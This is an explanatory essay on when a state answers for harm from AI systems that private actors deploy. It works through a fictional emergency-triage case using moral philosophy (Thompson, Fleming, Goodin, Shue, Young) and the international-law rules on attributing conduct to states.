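# State responsibility for AI systems deployed by many private actors

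## What state responsibility means and who decides how AI is used

State responsibility is a state's obligation to answer for a breach of its legal duties by stopping the breach and repairing the harm. The clearest cases involve people who work for the state, such as a soldier who shells a market or a police officer who beats a prisoner. Artificial intelligence (AI) rarely fits that pattern, because firms, hospitals, schools and individuals deploy most AI systems without day-to-day direction from a government. Many of those systems, however, rely on models from a handful of companies. Any attempt to hold a state responsible for harm done by an AI system has to account for both facts.

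### A hospital, a triage tool and five decisions

Suppose a private hospital buys software to help with triage, the sorting of emergency patients by urgency. A small company wrote the software, which runs on a large language model (a general-purpose text system) rented from one of the biggest AI firms. A woman arrives at night, feverish and confused. Her record carries a stigmatising label from an earlier visit. The software places her in the second-least urgent of five levels, and the nurse on duty accepts the ranking. She has a blood infection that needs treatment within an hour, but she waits three hours and survives with permanent damage.

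The woman is fictional, but researchers have produced a similar outcome in tests. *Scientists tested AI tools that help ERs decide who goes first* (Alexander, 2026) describes an experiment at UT Southwestern Medical Center in Texas. The researchers took real emergency records from two American hospital systems and paired patients who looked equally sick on arrival, though only one of each pair later got worse. They asked AI models which patient to see first, then changed one detail. Across 221,556 tests, a single stigmatising detail moved some of the high-risk patients down the queue.

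Triage software can still be a good idea. *Emergency department triaging decisions supported by artificial intelligence (AI)* (Xi, 2026) reports that a tool used in one emergency department helped nurses identify critically ill patients more accurately and shortened the time patients spent there. A government that banned such tools outright would also have to answer for harm to patients.

The *developer* is the organisation that trains an AI model and decides how to release it. In this case it is a *frontier developer*, one of the few companies that train the most capable general-purpose models. It chose the training data and the tests, and wrote terms of use that allow medical products, but it has never heard of the hospital.

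The application builder picked the model, wrote the standing instructions that turn it into a triage tool, and decided which parts of a patient's record it reads. The choice of model can matter a great deal. *Is Artificial Intelligence Ready for Emergency Department Triage?* (Nedos, Zagalioti and colleagues, 2026) tested seven models from 2025 with identical instructions on 39,375 past cases from a hospital in Thessaloniki. One task was to predict which patients the doctors had admitted. Qwen, a Chinese model, flagged about 79% of them, but would also have admitted many patients needlessly. GPT-5 in its Instant mode flagged fewer than 25%. Newer models have overtaken all seven, so the scores are dated, but switching models may still replace one kind of error with another.

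The hospital is the *deployer*, meaning the person or organisation that uses an AI system for a purpose it chooses. It decided to buy the tool and install it at the front door rather than in the billing office. It also decided whether to test the tool on its own past patients and how many nurses would be on shift. The nurse decided to accept the ranking.

The Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates medical devices in the United States, had decided the least. On 19 October 2026, the American Hospital Association was still sending the agency recommendations on "potential regulatory frameworks" for devices that use generative AI, according to AHA News' *AHA details recommendations to FDA on regulatory frameworks for GenAI-enabled medical devices* (2026).

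*Deployment authority* is the practical and legal power to decide where an AI system runs, what it is used for and what safeguards it has. The hospital held most of this authority, but the builder had fixed the product's purpose and the developer could have refused medical customers. The developer would have had far less authority over an *open-weight model*, whose trained parameters anyone can download and run without the developer's continuing permission.

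### What it means for a state to answer

If the woman demands that her government answer for what happened, she could be asking for several things, and she may get one without the others.

She may want money, which is a question of *liability*, a legal obligation to compensate for harm. Liability does not always depend on wrongdoing. A statute or treaty can oblige a state to pay for an accident it did not cause. She may want an explanation, which is a question of *accountability*, a relationship in which an actor must explain its conduct to others who can judge it and impose consequences. A health minister who is questioned by a parliamentary committee and then loses the post has been held accountable, even if the woman is no better off. Or she may want the government to make the hospital switch the tool off. This requires *direction*, the ability of a public authority to determine what developers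 or deployers do, as distinct from holding them to account afterwards.

The power to direct how a tool is used is often separate from responsibility for its effects. A ministry may have the power to order the tool out of service and still owe the woman nothing, because it broke no duty towards her. A state that neglected a duty to regulate may have to answer for the result, even though no official ever touched the software or had the legal power to.

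A private hospital's mistake is not ordinarily the state's mistake, so a claim of state responsibility must link the state to the harm. *Attribution* treats an act or omission as the state's own under a legal rule, for instance because the hospital was exercising public powers when it turned patients away. *Due diligence* is the state's own duty to take reasonable steps to prevent harm. The mistake remains the hospital's, and a court judges the steps the government took, not just the result. Under that standard, the state could lose even if nobody in government knew that the tool existed, provided a reasonable government would have found out. If the government took reasonable steps, it could win despite the woman's terrible injuries.

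### The problem of many hands

In the hospital case, everyone contributed a little to the outcome, which makes it hard to hold anyone responsible. The political theorist Dennis Thompson named this difficulty the *problem of many hands* in *Moral Responsibility of Public Officials* (1980), which was about governments. The two customary responses were to blame whoever was at the top or to blame the whole body collectively. Thompson argued that both distort what responsibility means, and that it is better to ask what part each person played.

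*Designing Responsibility* (Thompson, 2017), a later essay, gives a fuller version of the test for responsibility. It holds people responsible for an outcome insofar as their acts or omissions were a cause of it, and insofar as they acted neither in ignorance nor under compulsion. The conditions are therefore causal contribution, knowledge and control. Every party to the hospital case can claim that at least one of these was missing, though some can do so more convincingly than others.

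The developer pleads ignorance because its staff did not know this hospital, its patients or the builder's instructions. Thompson accepts ignorance as an excuse only where it is neither deliberate nor negligent. Thompson does not require that the developer could have foreseen the particular mistake, only that a competent person in its position should have expected mistakes of that kind. Narang, Addo and colleagues (2026), in *Assessing acuity in pediatric emergency department triage*, used notes from 228,104 visits and found that GPT-5-mini picked the sicker of two children 73% of the time. Given published results like these, a company that sells to medical customers cannot claim that it had no reason to expect a model to rank two patients wrongly.

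The supplier may then argue that a rival would have supplied a model if it had not. Thompson replies that if this excuse works for one supplier, it works for all of them, and then nobody is responsible. The causal test therefore needs to be adjusted so that an act still counts as a cause if it would have been necessary for the outcome had there been no other sufficient cause ready to take its place. In triage, the excuse is also factually weak, because the Thessaloniki results suggest that a rival's model might have erred in the other direction and sent the woman straight through.

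The builder designed and sold the product for triage, so it cannot easily deny knowledge or causal contribution. But it does not fully control the underlying model, which the developer may alter, or how the product is used, because the hospital decides whether its nurses treat a ranking as advice or as an instruction.

The hospital, by contrast, had control but lacked knowledge. *Ensure Accountability Across the AI Lifecycle and Value Chain* (2024), from NTIA, a US government technology policy agency, says that developers have privileged knowledge of their models, but that much of a system's real effect depends on the context in which a deployer uses it. Neither therefore has complete knowledge of the system. But some of the hospital's ignorance was its own choice. MedTech Dive reported that, among American hospitals that used predictive models in 2023, those that built their own were more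 likely to test them locally for accuracy and bias. Hospitals that buy their software also have patient records they can test it on.

The nurse's act came last and is the easiest to see, but the nurse had a full waiting room and a number on a screen. Thompson compares officials who say they had no choice to Aristotle's sea captain, who must throw the cargo overboard or lose the ship. The captain does choose, but from options that someone or something else has set, and a fair judgement has to specify which options were realistic. The nurse could perhaps have taken a second look at one feverish patient, and is responsible for little beyond not doing so.

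For the regulator, causal contribution is the doubtful condition. It did nothing to the woman, and nobody can be sure that a testing rule would have caught an error that depended on one label in one record. The regulator probably did not know which hospitals ran the tool either, but it had the authority to require testing. Thompson similarly argues that regulators may have had to let offshore oil companies take the greater risks of deep water, but could have required them to spend correspondingly more on safety.

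Even added together, these shares fall short of what happened to her. Thompson concedes that in large disasters the harm exceeds what the individual faults, even in sum, seem to deserve. The hospital case is harder in one respect than the cases Thompson mainly had in mind. An oil company or a ministry has a hierarchy with somebody at the top. Here the developer, the builder, the hospital and the regulator are separate bodies that deal with one another through contracts or not at all, and no manager is in charge of all four.

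Thompson proposes appointing people in advance to watch the structure and repair it, instead of searching the past for a culprit large enough to blame. If these overseers neglect the job, it will be clear who is responsible for the next failure. They must be independent, so that they do not act under pressure, and well informed, so that they do not act in ignorance. These requirements are hard to meet together, because people learn an organisation's weak spots mostly from the inside. Thompson admits that the remedy also increases the number of people involved. For it to work across a developer, a software company and a hospital, the overseer needs authority over all three, and the obvious candidate is the state or a body it creates.

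### Many deployers, few suppliers

Counting the organisations in the hospital's position turns out to be awkward. Every two weeks the US Census Bureau asks a sample of businesses whether they have used AI in any business function. In the survey that ran to 1 November 2026, 25.0% of all employers said yes, and 25.3% of those in health care and social assistance, according to Kent Applied's *Healthcare's AI use, every two weeks*. Large firms are well ahead. Willison (2026), in *The U.S. Census Bureau and “Super Intelligence”*, averaged the six surveys up to 4 October and got 40.7% for firms with 250 or more employees, against 23.3% for those with one to four. Among firms with fewer than 50 employees, size made almost no difference. (The odd title refers to an executive order that led the Bureau to write "Super Intelligence" in place of "Artificial Intelligence" in its question from 19 October,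 so the November figures may not line up exactly with earlier ones.)

Other counts run much higher. Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues (2026), in *Firm Data on AI*, surveyed nearly 6,000 senior executives in the United States, Britain, Germany and Australia and found that 69% of firms use AI. More than 80% of the doctors in the American Medical Association's *2026 Physician Survey on Augmented Intelligence* (2026) use AI professionally. Part of the gap arises because some surveys give a two-person clinic the same weight as a hospital chain, and larger firms are more likely to use AI. *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* (2026), which uses Census data from the turn of the year, puts use at 18% of firms, but 32% when firms are weighted by number of staff. Another part may be that doctors use tools their employers do not count.

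Patients also use AI systems directly, with no hospital involved. Researchers at Mount Sinai in New York tested the consumer service ChatGPT Health on 60 invented patients. It underrated the urgency of more than half of the cases that needed emergency care, according to Becker's Hospital Review's *Mount Sinai raises concerns over ChatGPT triage safety*. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) estimated in the second *International AI Safety Report* that at least 700 million people worldwide were using leading AI systems every week by February 2026.

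A few companies supply most of the AI that businesses buy. Ramp, a company that handles business spending, can see which AI firms its clients pay. *New Fronts in the AI Trade Part 1* (Kharazian, 2026) reports that in October 2026, 56.8% of Ramp's clients paid for AI of some kind, 44.8% paid Anthropic and 40.6% paid OpenAI. SpaceXAI was third at 6.3%. Four model lines, all from Anthropic and OpenAI, took 69.5% of spending. Ramp's *Cracks in the AI Thesis Part 3* reports that Mistral, the French developer, had under 1% of US firms as customers in September.

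These figures are shares of firms that pay each supplier, not market shares, and they overlap because many firms pay more than one. FRED Blog's *Which businesses are using AI technology?* (2026) notes that the index misses free tools, such as Google's Gemini, and AI that comes inside other software. Because of the second gap, the index would miss the hospital in the triage case, which pays a software company that in turn pays the developer. In the same index, use is heaviest in the information sector, followed by finance and insurance, while health care is in the lower half of the industries ranked.

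Spending on AI is far more concentrated than its use. According to Kharazian's figures, 1% of businesses bring in 80% of the two leaders' revenue, and most of those businesses are venture-backed technology, finance and technical-services companies. A regulator that followed the spending would find software companies long before it found emergency rooms, if it found them at all. A few products can also dominate the market between developers and hospitals. Among American hospitals that use Epic's records software, three products made up more than 80% of AI note-taking installations, according to TechTarget's *Two-thirds of Epic hospitals have adopted ambient AI tools*.

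People who argue about "concentrated AI" often mean different things by it. A forum essay, *Distinguishing ways AI can be “concentrated”*, separates three meanings. Development is concentrated if few organisations build the leading models. Service provision, or hosting, is concentrated if few companies run the models on their servers and sell access. Control is concentrated if few people determine which tasks the systems perform. According to the essay, there are clear signs of concentration in development and moderately strong evidence of it in hosting, while control is spread widely among users. The essay gives no figures to support these judgements, though the Ramp data fit the one about development.

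A reader of the essay objected that these are links in a chain rather than separate dimensions, because whoever owns the models or the servers can cut everyone else off. The author replied that Amazon rents out computers and could in principle shut any customer down, but it depends on the rental income and lets customers run more or less what they want. Contracts and law may turn that freedom into a right. The author conceded that control might be more centralised than it looks, and that a government could always nationalise the models and servers.

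Both views have merit, but in different situations. In everyday use, the hospital decides what the triage tool does, so a search for whoever chose the harmful use leads to the hospital. When a government wants a model withdrawn, the developer or the host can withdraw it from every hospital that depends on it, except those running a downloaded copy. Ramp's economists find that companies are switching between models more and more easily, so an order to one developer may send its customers to another.

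National borders further complicate state responsibility. The leading AI developers are American, with Chinese companies some way behind, but organizations around the world deploy AI. Most governments can license a hospital that uses a model to rank its patients, but few can summon the company that developed the model.

The first question is how a state comes to answer for an AI system that it neither built nor runs. The law might treat the act of a deployer, such as a hospital, as the state's own. The state might have failed to regulate, its courts might let victims claim compensation from it, or a treaty might require it to pay. The second question is whether the answer changes when a few large developers supply all those deployers, and one or two governments can easily regulate those developers but hardly any others can.

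## Why a state might answer for harm it did not cause directly

No official chose the triage tool, installed it or accepted its ranking, so the injured woman needs a reason why her government should answer for what happened. Political philosophers have offered two kinds of reason. Some argue that a state should answer for what people do in its name. Others argue that it should answer for harm to the people who depend on it because of what it owes them, whoever did the harm.

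### Acting in the name of the state

Only people can act, so it is not obvious how a state can be responsible for anything. In *Leviathan on a Leash*, the political theorist Sean Fleming (2020) uses the example of Greek public debt, which is owed by Greece itself. The ministers who borrowed the money do not repay it personally or take the debt with them when they leave office. Individual Greeks do not each owe a share either, because the total does not fall when one of them dies.

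*Moral agents and legal persons* (Fleming, 2017) compares two established theories of state responsibility. According to the *agential theory*, which prevails in philosophy and international relations, a state is a moral agent much like a human being. It can deliberate and act on purpose, and it is held responsible on the model of a criminal trial. On this view, the woman could blame the state if the state, as a body, had decided to leave triage software unregulated. She might even blame it for never having considered the matter, since some defenders of the theory hold that states can be negligent. But the theory requires the state to have something like a mind of its own, and Fleming doubts that an idea developed for committees can be scaled up to states. It is hard to say what "the state" thought about triage software if the health ministry, the licensing office and the device regulator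 each assumed that one of the others was handling it.

According to the *functional theory*, which prevails in international law, a state is a legal person that acts only through its officials. It answers for their acts much as an employer has to pay when an employee injures someone on the job, whether or not the employer meant any harm, so the theory doesn't require the state to have a group mind. The theory also explains why international law requires states to repair wrongs but does not convict them of crimes. In the hospital case, however, it assigns responsibility to the hospital, because the hospital employs the nurse. If the same nurse had accepted the same ranking in a government hospital, the state could have been responsible.

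Fleming prefers a third account, adapted from the seventeenth-century philosopher Thomas Hobbes. For Hobbes, a state is like a character in a play: it has no will of its own and cannot speak until an actor plays it. Fleming notes in *Introduction to Leviathan on a Leash* that Hobbes listed churches, hospitals and bridges among the lifeless things that can have rights and obligations if someone has the authority to speak for them. In the *Hobbesian theory*, citizens authorise a government, the government acts in the name of the state, the state owns the resulting debts and obligations, and the citizens bear the burden. A state therefore answers for the acts of its authorised representatives. Hobbes also thought a sovereign's authority was unlimited and irrevocable. Fleming drops that part because nobody could hold such a sovereign to any obligation.

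A wrongful act can count as a state's own without making the state guilty. Fleming illustrates this in *Reply to Critics* with an estate agent whose client wants a house and does not care about the colour. The agent likes red houses and buys one, so the client has bought a red house without ever intending to buy a red one. The agent's action is attributed to the client, but the agent's intention is not. Similarly, if a soldier murders a civilian, the killing is the state's act, but the guilt is the soldier's. The duty to explain also stays with people, because a state, like a character in a play, cannot explain itself. If the state did have to answer for the triage tool, a minister would have to give the explanation and taxpayers would bear the cost.

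Any claim against a state raises three questions, which Fleming summarised for Wessels in the interview *Dr Sean Fleming*. The first, attribution, is what distinguishes an act of the state from a private act. The second, identity, is how a state remains the same state when its government, territory or population changes. The third, distribution, is who should bear the cost. Identity is the easiest in the hospital case. If it turns out in ten years that the tool has always misranked patients, the government then in office cannot excuse itself by saying that its predecessor issued the licence. Distribution is harder, but it matters only if the state is responsible, and attribution makes that difficult to establish.

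### A licensed company does not speak for the state

By licensing the hospital, the state in one sense authorised what it did, but a state can authorise an activity without authorising anyone to represent it. Fleming compares registering a company to issuing a driving licence, which does not make the driver a representative of the government. Similarly, BP has its headquarters in London and exists under British law, but that does not make the 2010 Deepwater Horizon oil spill in the Gulf of Mexico an act of the United Kingdom.

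The best evidence that a body represents a state is that the state controls it. When a constable in a Canadian drug squad arrests someone, the arrest is also an act of the squad, the national police and Canada, because each controls the smaller unit inside it. Fleming puts private companies at the other end of the scale, with many cases in between. Malaysia's full ownership of the oil company Petronas creates a stronger presumption that the company represents the state than Norway's two-thirds stake in Equinor does. The United States counts as having imprisoned people in private prisons because the government hired the companies to hold them.

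A private hospital that treats paying patients resembles BP. If the government had hired it to run the district's only emergency room, it would be more like the private prison. The legal rules of attribution determine exactly where the line falls. The government's power to order the hospital to switch off its software does not settle the question, because governments have similar powers over nearly every business. If such powers amounted to control in Fleming's sense, BP would have represented Britain.

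The other two theories have the same difficulty, since no official ranked the woman, and the state as a body did not decide to rank her. All three do cover the regulator, whose staff are officials with authority to act for the state. If they did nothing about triage software, their inaction is the state's inaction. But an omission is a wrong only if there was a duty to act, and that duty has to come from something other than a theory about whose conduct belongs to the state.

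### When the representative is a machine

AI seems to change this, because software can now do things that no particular person decided on. Fleming discusses this problem at the end of *Leviathan on a Leash*. Suppose a soldier sends a self-driving vehicle to deliver supplies, and it swerves onto the pavement and hits a pedestrian. The soldier only typed in the destination. The manufacturer may have been careful, and the vehicle learned part of its behaviour on the road. Existing theories require an act of state to be the act of some individual, so if nobody can trace the swerve to a person, it seems nobody can trace it to the state either. Fleming calls this an attribution gap.

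In 2017 the European Parliament suggested that the most autonomous robots might become "electronic persons", with an insurance fund to pay for the damage they do. Fleming thinks it is simpler to treat the machine as a representative that can act for someone but cannot take responsibility for anything. If an army authorises an autonomous vehicle to act for the state, the state is responsible for any accident the vehicle causes, and there is no need to find a person in between. Whoever deploys a machine authorises it and can be made to pay for what it does, even without being at fault.

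Fleming expects state responsibility to grow as a result, and criminal trials of individuals to become rarer, because intentions will be harder to find. He suggests satisfying the public's wish to see someone punished by reviving deodand, an old English practice under which the owner of an object that had killed someone forfeited it to the Crown. That would work better for a car than for a triage tool, because the hospital only rents access to the model and the developer could sell the same access to another hospital.

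These proposals mostly concern machines that belong to the state, such as military vehicles and weapons. Fleming says that corporations could answer for their own machines. Under the representative model, the triage tool's ranking would be the hospital's act even if no nurse had looked at the screen. That would help the woman if she sued the hospital, but it would not help her hold the state responsible, because the hospital still does not act in the state's name.

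### Duties to people who depend on others

In *Protecting the Vulnerable* (1985), the political philosopher Robert Goodin argues that special duties come from vulnerability, not, as people often suppose, from promises or contracts. On his view, the more a person's interests depend on someone else's choices, the more that other person owes them. Parents owe their children more than strangers do because the children's welfare depends so heavily on what their parents do, and the same reasoning applies to doctors and patients.

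The feverish woman depended most on the nurse and the hospital. She also depended on the government, because she could not inspect the software herself and, with a blood infection, was too ill to look for a hospital that had tested its tools. A regulator can require those tests before a patient falls ill.

However, she was also vulnerable to the builder, the developer and regulators in the developer's home country, so vulnerability does not single out her own government. Goodin addresses this in *What Is So Special about Our Fellow Countrymen?* (1988) with the example of a drowning swimmer. Everyone on the beach has a duty to help, but they would get in each other's way if they all swam out at once, so the beach has a lifeguard. Goodin thinks states work similarly. People everywhere have general duties to one another, and dividing the world into states assigns each person's protection to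 a particular body that can provide it. If that body fails or cannot act, the duty returns to the others. So if her country's regulator cannot get safety data from an American developer, Goodin's argument gives the American government a reason to help, even though she has never voted or paid taxes in the United States.

*Responsibilities* (Goodin 1986) describes what an assigned duty requires. Someone responsible for a result does not have to bring it about personally, but they do have to satisfy themselves that some process will, check from time to time that the process still works, and change it if it does not. In the hospital case, trained nurses sorted the patients when the government licensed the hospital, and the licensing office may have had good reason to be satisfied with that. Later the hospital put a computer program between the patient and the nurse. If no official has checked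 since then, the government has failed in its own duty, regardless of who was to blame for the ranking.

Nearly everybody is vulnerable to somebody, though, and a government that tried to check everything would be intolerable, because it would have to read medical records and perhaps what people at home tell a chatbot about their chest pain. Henry Shue's *Basic Rights* (1980) suggests a limit by treating a right as a claim to social guarantees against standard threats, which are serious, common dangers that society can do something about. Such a right does not guarantee that nothing will ever go wrong. Published tests have found wrong rankings often enough to make them a standard threat in emergency medicine.

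A regulator could also check a process without watching the people who use it, for example by requiring tests on invented patients like the ones the Mount Sinai researchers ran on ChatGPT Health. Such tests would not cover someone who downloads an open-weight model and adapts it at home, because there is no supplier whose current product a regulator could test. The government could only find out what that person does with the model by inspecting their computer, and few philosophers of any school, if any, would say that a duty of protection goes that far.

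### Harm that nobody's misconduct explains

Even a conscientious inspector might find nothing wrong at the hospital. The clinician who put the stigmatising label in the woman's record may have followed the normal practice of the time. The hospital was right to keep the record, and the software read all of it, as its builder designed it to. Patients with such labels could wait longer in many hospitals even if no one broke a rule.

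The political theorist Iris Marion Young called this *structural injustice*. The main example in *Responsibility for Justice* (2011) is Sandy, a single mother who has to leave her flat because the building is being converted. She spends her savings on a car to get to work from somewhere cheaper, then finds a new landlord wants three months' rent in advance. She and her children may end up homeless, although the landlords, the agents and the developer have all acted within the law and in most cases decently.

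Young thinks that in such cases everyone who takes part in the process shares a responsibility to change it, and that looking for a culprit is a mistake. How much each should do depends on their power, privilege, interest in change and ability to organise others. A health ministry has a lot of power over how hospitals write and share records, so it has a large part of the responsibility. But Young does not want citizens to leave the problem to the government, and thinks that even the victims have some responsibility to change the process, because they have the greatest interest in change.

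Young's account explains better than Goodin's why a government should look for patterns across hospitals. It helps the woman herself much less, because responsibility in Young's sense is about the future and carries no blame or compensation. Martha Nussbaum objected in the foreword to Young's book that people do deserve blame if they have a responsibility to change something and years later have done nothing. With that amendment, a ministry that learned of the problem and ignored it would eventually be at fault, instead of having a responsibility indefinitely without blame.

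### Backup duties and the taxpayer's bill

The woman needs rehabilitation now, and perhaps an income. Shue offers her more than Young does, because in *Basic Rights* every basic right comes with three duties. Everyone must avoid depriving people of what they have a right to. Someone must protect people from being deprived, by enforcing the first duty and designing institutions that do not give anyone strong incentives to violate it. And someone must aid people who are deprived despite these duties.

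Shue gives the example of a village that lives on black beans. A company offers the largest landowner a secure contract to grow flowers for export, and other landowners in the region accept the same offer. The price of beans soars, farm labourers lose their seasonal work, and their children become malnourished. The contracts are legal and nobody wants to hurt the children. Shue argues that the harm was still preventable, because the law could have ruled out contracts with that effect or provided for the families who lost out.

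In the hospital case, the hospital owed the woman care first. If it failed and cannot make up for it, the duty to aid her falls to a backup. The state is the natural candidate, since it can raise the money and reach people whom no insurer or charity covers. She would not have to show that an official was careless, but she might not get much. Shue was defending a minimum that includes physical security, food, clean water and basic preventive health care, and it takes a somewhat broad reading to include emergency medicine. A duty to aid would more readily cover her rehabilitation than compensate her for the career she lost.

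Taxpayers who have never heard of the hospital will pay for any compensation she gets. Fleming does not claim that this is fair. The people who pay for a state's wrongs have often done nothing to deserve it, and by the standards of personal morality the practice looks like guilt by association. Fleming defends it as legitimate in politics, under certain conditions, because citizens authorise the governments that act for them. Chinen (2014), in *Complexity Theory and the Horizontal and Vertical Dimensions of State Responsibility*, reviews the moral arguments for passing a state's responsibility on to its citizens and finds none completely satisfying.

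Fleming replies in part by distinguishing *diffuse* from *burdensome* liability. A debt of a million dollars is diffuse. It is too small next to a national budget for any citizen to notice, so citizens have no compelling objection to paying it. Greece's debts during the financial crisis were burdensome because they made people's lives noticeably worse. Objections to a burdensome liability deserve a hearing, especially from people whose interests were not really represented in the decision, such as young Greeks born after the state borrowed most of the money. Most people did not choose their state and can leave it only with great difficulty, unlike members of a university, who accept its debts when they join and can leave fairly easily.

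In a country of 50 million people, a $1 million award for one triage claim is a diffuse liability, costing each person two cents. But hospitals that rent the same model may make the same mistakes. If a hypothetical 10,000 patients had the same claim, the awards would total $10 billion, or $200 per person. Reliance on a few suppliers could therefore turn a diffuse liability into a burdensome one.

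The distinction also addresses only one version of the complaint. Fleming applies it to responsibilities that are otherwise valid, so it can show that a cost is bearable but not that the state owes it. Answering taxpayers who say "this was not our doing" still requires Goodin's or Shue's argument. But the woman did not choose the harm either, and if nobody else pays, she bears the whole cost, which is certainly burdensome for her.

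A more practical worry is that companies will be less careful if the state pays for their mistakes. Sætra (2021), in *Confounding Complexity of Machine Action*, raises a similar concern about the designers of machines. If unpredictability is an excuse, designers have a reason to make their machines less predictable, and if they do not bear the consequences of a risk, they have a reason to take more risk. A hospital that knew the government would compensate its patients could likewise save money by not testing the tool.

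On Shue's account, the state's duty is a backup, and the hospital remains responsible. The government can therefore pay the woman promptly and then recover the money from the hospital or the software company. Recovering it from the company fails if the company is bankrupt, which is a real possibility for a small firm that faces thousands of identical claims. The government could guard against that by requiring insurance before anyone deploys such a tool, or by making the industry pay into a public compensation fund.

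A state that refuses to compensate injured people also creates a moral hazard. Triage software, for example, may shorten queues and save money in a health system that the government has to finance. If patients injured by the software's mistakes are not compensated, the government gets the savings and has less reason to find out how often the software is wrong.

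## When a private AI deployment counts as an act of the state

A private hospital falls somewhere between Fleming's examples of BP and a private prison. The Articles on State Responsibility, written by the International Law Commission (2001), a United Nations body of legal experts, set out rules for deciding whether the hospital's conduct counts as an act of the state. The International Court of Justice (ICJ), which hears disputes between states, treats the central articles as customary law, although the Articles are not a treaty.

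Under Article 2, a state is responsible when an act is attributable to it and breaches one of its international obligations, for instance under a human rights treaty. Attribution determines only whose act it was. Private conduct is not normally attributable to the state, and the list of exceptions is closed unless states agree on a special rule. The same triage software error can therefore be attributable to the state in one hospital but not in another.

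### A public hospital and a model it did not build

Suppose the injured woman had gone to a hospital run by the public health service. Article 4 makes the conduct of any state organ, including a local body, an act of the state, whatever its function and however junior the official. The International Law Commission gives a section of a health service as an example of an organ that one state might lend to another during an epidemic. A nurse's decision in such a service to accept the software's ranking is therefore an act of the state.

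If a hospital in fact works as a state organ, the government cannot avoid responsibility by writing into its own law that the hospital is not one. But public ownership alone does not make a hospital an organ. The Commission presumes that a state-owned company is separate from the state. It cites a case in which a state oil company seized property, and the tribunal did not attribute the seizure to Iran because nobody had proved that the government used its ownership to direct the seizure. A hospital that operates as a separate company might therefore fall outside Article 4 even if the government holds every share.

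Attribution depends on who acted, so it makes no difference that a foreign developer trained the model, just as an army is responsible for firing a shell whoever made it. AI does raise one difficulty, because the law attributes human conduct. If a nurse clicks through a system's rankings too fast for anyone to check them, it is unclear whether the nurse has done anything that could be attributed. Boutin, in *State responsibility in relation to military applications of artificial intelligence* (2023), argues that one should then look further up the hierarchy. People there decided to adopt the system and how much supervision it needed, and in a public hospital they are officials too.

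Boutin writes about armed forces but thinks that many of the arguments apply to other government uses. These arguments make Fleming's attribution gap look smaller, because someone chose to send a self-driving vehicle that might swerve, even though the swerve itself may have been no one's choice. Boutin also argues that a state's duties begin when it buys a system. The state must ask the supplier how the system works and test it, and it cannot plead ignorance if it chose not to find out.

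### A city chatbot and a targeting system

In 2023, New York City launched an AI chatbot built with Microsoft's AI services to answer business owners' questions on its official MyCity website. Lecher (2024) reported in The Markup article *NYC's AI Chatbot Tells Businesses to Break the Law* that the chatbot told employers they could take a cut of their workers' tips and told landlords they could turn away tenants who pay with housing vouchers, both of which are illegal in the city.

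Attribution is easy for New York's MyCity chatbot because a city government is a state organ. The Commission also notes that official guidance to private businesses is clearly attributable to the state that gives it. The United States would have to answer internationally for the chatbot even if the federal government had no power to take it down. In the *LaGrand* case, the ICJ told the United States to do all it could to stop an execution, although the decision lay with the governor of Arizona. The rest of the claim would be much weaker. The Markup's test questions prove that the chatbot gave bad advice, but not that an employer acted on it, and wrong advice about tips does not obviously breach any international obligation.

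A far graver case comes from the 2026 war with Iran, though many of its facts are in dispute. The US Department of Defense started Project Maven to process drone footage with machine learning. Newsweek (2026), in *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI*, reported that the Maven system, which Palantir supplies, helped strike more than 1,000 targets in 24 hours. One strike in the war killed about 120 children at a school in Minab.

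Nobody has publicly established what part AI played in that strike. Press reports citing American officials blame old intelligence, ignored warnings and too much reliance on AI. By 26 November the Pentagon had not released its findings. Palantir says there is no evidence that its software was at fault, according to Outlook India's *Outdated Intelligence, Stale Imagery* (2026). Maven reportedly ran Anthropic's model Claude at the time. The Next Web reported in June 2026 that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, did not know what role, if any, Claude had played, and said a human makes the final decision.

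If American forces carried out the strike, it was an act of the United States, whether the error began with Claude, Palantir's software, an outdated map or a rushed officer. The disputed facts affect whether the strike was unlawful, because the law of war requires attackers to take precautions, and a commander who ignored a warning is in a worse legal position than one who never received it. They also affect whether anyone could bring a claim against Palantir or Anthropic, neither of which became part of the American state by supplying it.

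### A private hospital with legal powers

In the second arrangement, the hospital is private, but the law gives it some public powers. Article 5 attributes to the state the conduct of a body that is not a state organ if the state's law empowers it to exercise "elements of the governmental authority" and it is using that authority at the time. The Commission's example is a railway company with police powers. The company's use of those powers counts as an act of the state, but its ticket sales do not.

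Suppose a statute lets a private hospital detain patients with dangerous infections, and the hospital uses software to decide whom to hold. If the software picks the wrong person, the detention is the state's act. The government need not have controlled the decision or even known about it, because Article 5 covers bodies that use their own discretion.

The feverish woman's case is harder because nobody detained her. Ranking patients for treatment looks more like selling tickets than like policing, so Article 5 would probably not help her at this hospital. She could argue that emergency care is a governmental function in her country, and the Commission accepts that the answer varies with a society's history and traditions. The answer also depends on which powers the law gives the hospital, how and for what purpose it gives them, and how far the hospital is accountable to the government for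 using them. A statute that made the hospital the only route to publicly funded emergency treatment would support her claim, but a notice that the hospital accepts public patients would not.

### A firm that follows a ministry's instructions

Next, suppose a health ministry hires a private firm, which has no public powers, to run triage for a group of clinics. The ministry tells the firm to assign patients whose records contain certain labels to the two least urgent levels unless a doctor objects. The firm programs the software accordingly, and the woman waits three hours.

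Under Article 8, conduct is attributed to the state if the people responsible were in fact acting on its instructions, under its direction, or under its control when they did it. The activity does not have to be governmental, so it does not matter whether triage is a public function. But the instruction must concern the conduct that caused the harm. If the ministry had asked only for shorter queues, and the firm had decided on its own to let the software use old labels, the ministry's instructions would not make the ranking an act of the state under Article 8.

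Ministries rarely leave an incriminating written order, so claimants often have to prove control instead. The leading cases on control are about wars. In the 1980s the United States gave heavy subsidies and other support to the contras, who were fighting Nicaragua's government. In 1986 the ICJ held the United States responsible for its own support, but refused to treat everything the contras did as an American act. General control over a force that depended heavily on American help was not enough. Nicaragua had to prove that the United States had "effective control" of the operations in which the contras committed the abuses.

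The court applied the same test in its 2007 judgment in a genocide case brought by Bosnia and Herzegovina, which included the massacres at Srebrenica. The government in Belgrade had financed the Bosnian Serb forces and paid some of their officers. According to the ICJ's summary of its judgment, Bosnia had to show that Belgrade gave instructions for, or had effective control over, each operation in which the violations took place. The court concluded that members of the Bosnian Serb army's main staff had decided on the killings without instructions from Belgrade. It also found that these forces had real autonomy, so they did not depend on Belgrade completely enough to be equivalent to a state organ. Belgrade was still responsible for failing to prevent the genocide, under a separate duty.

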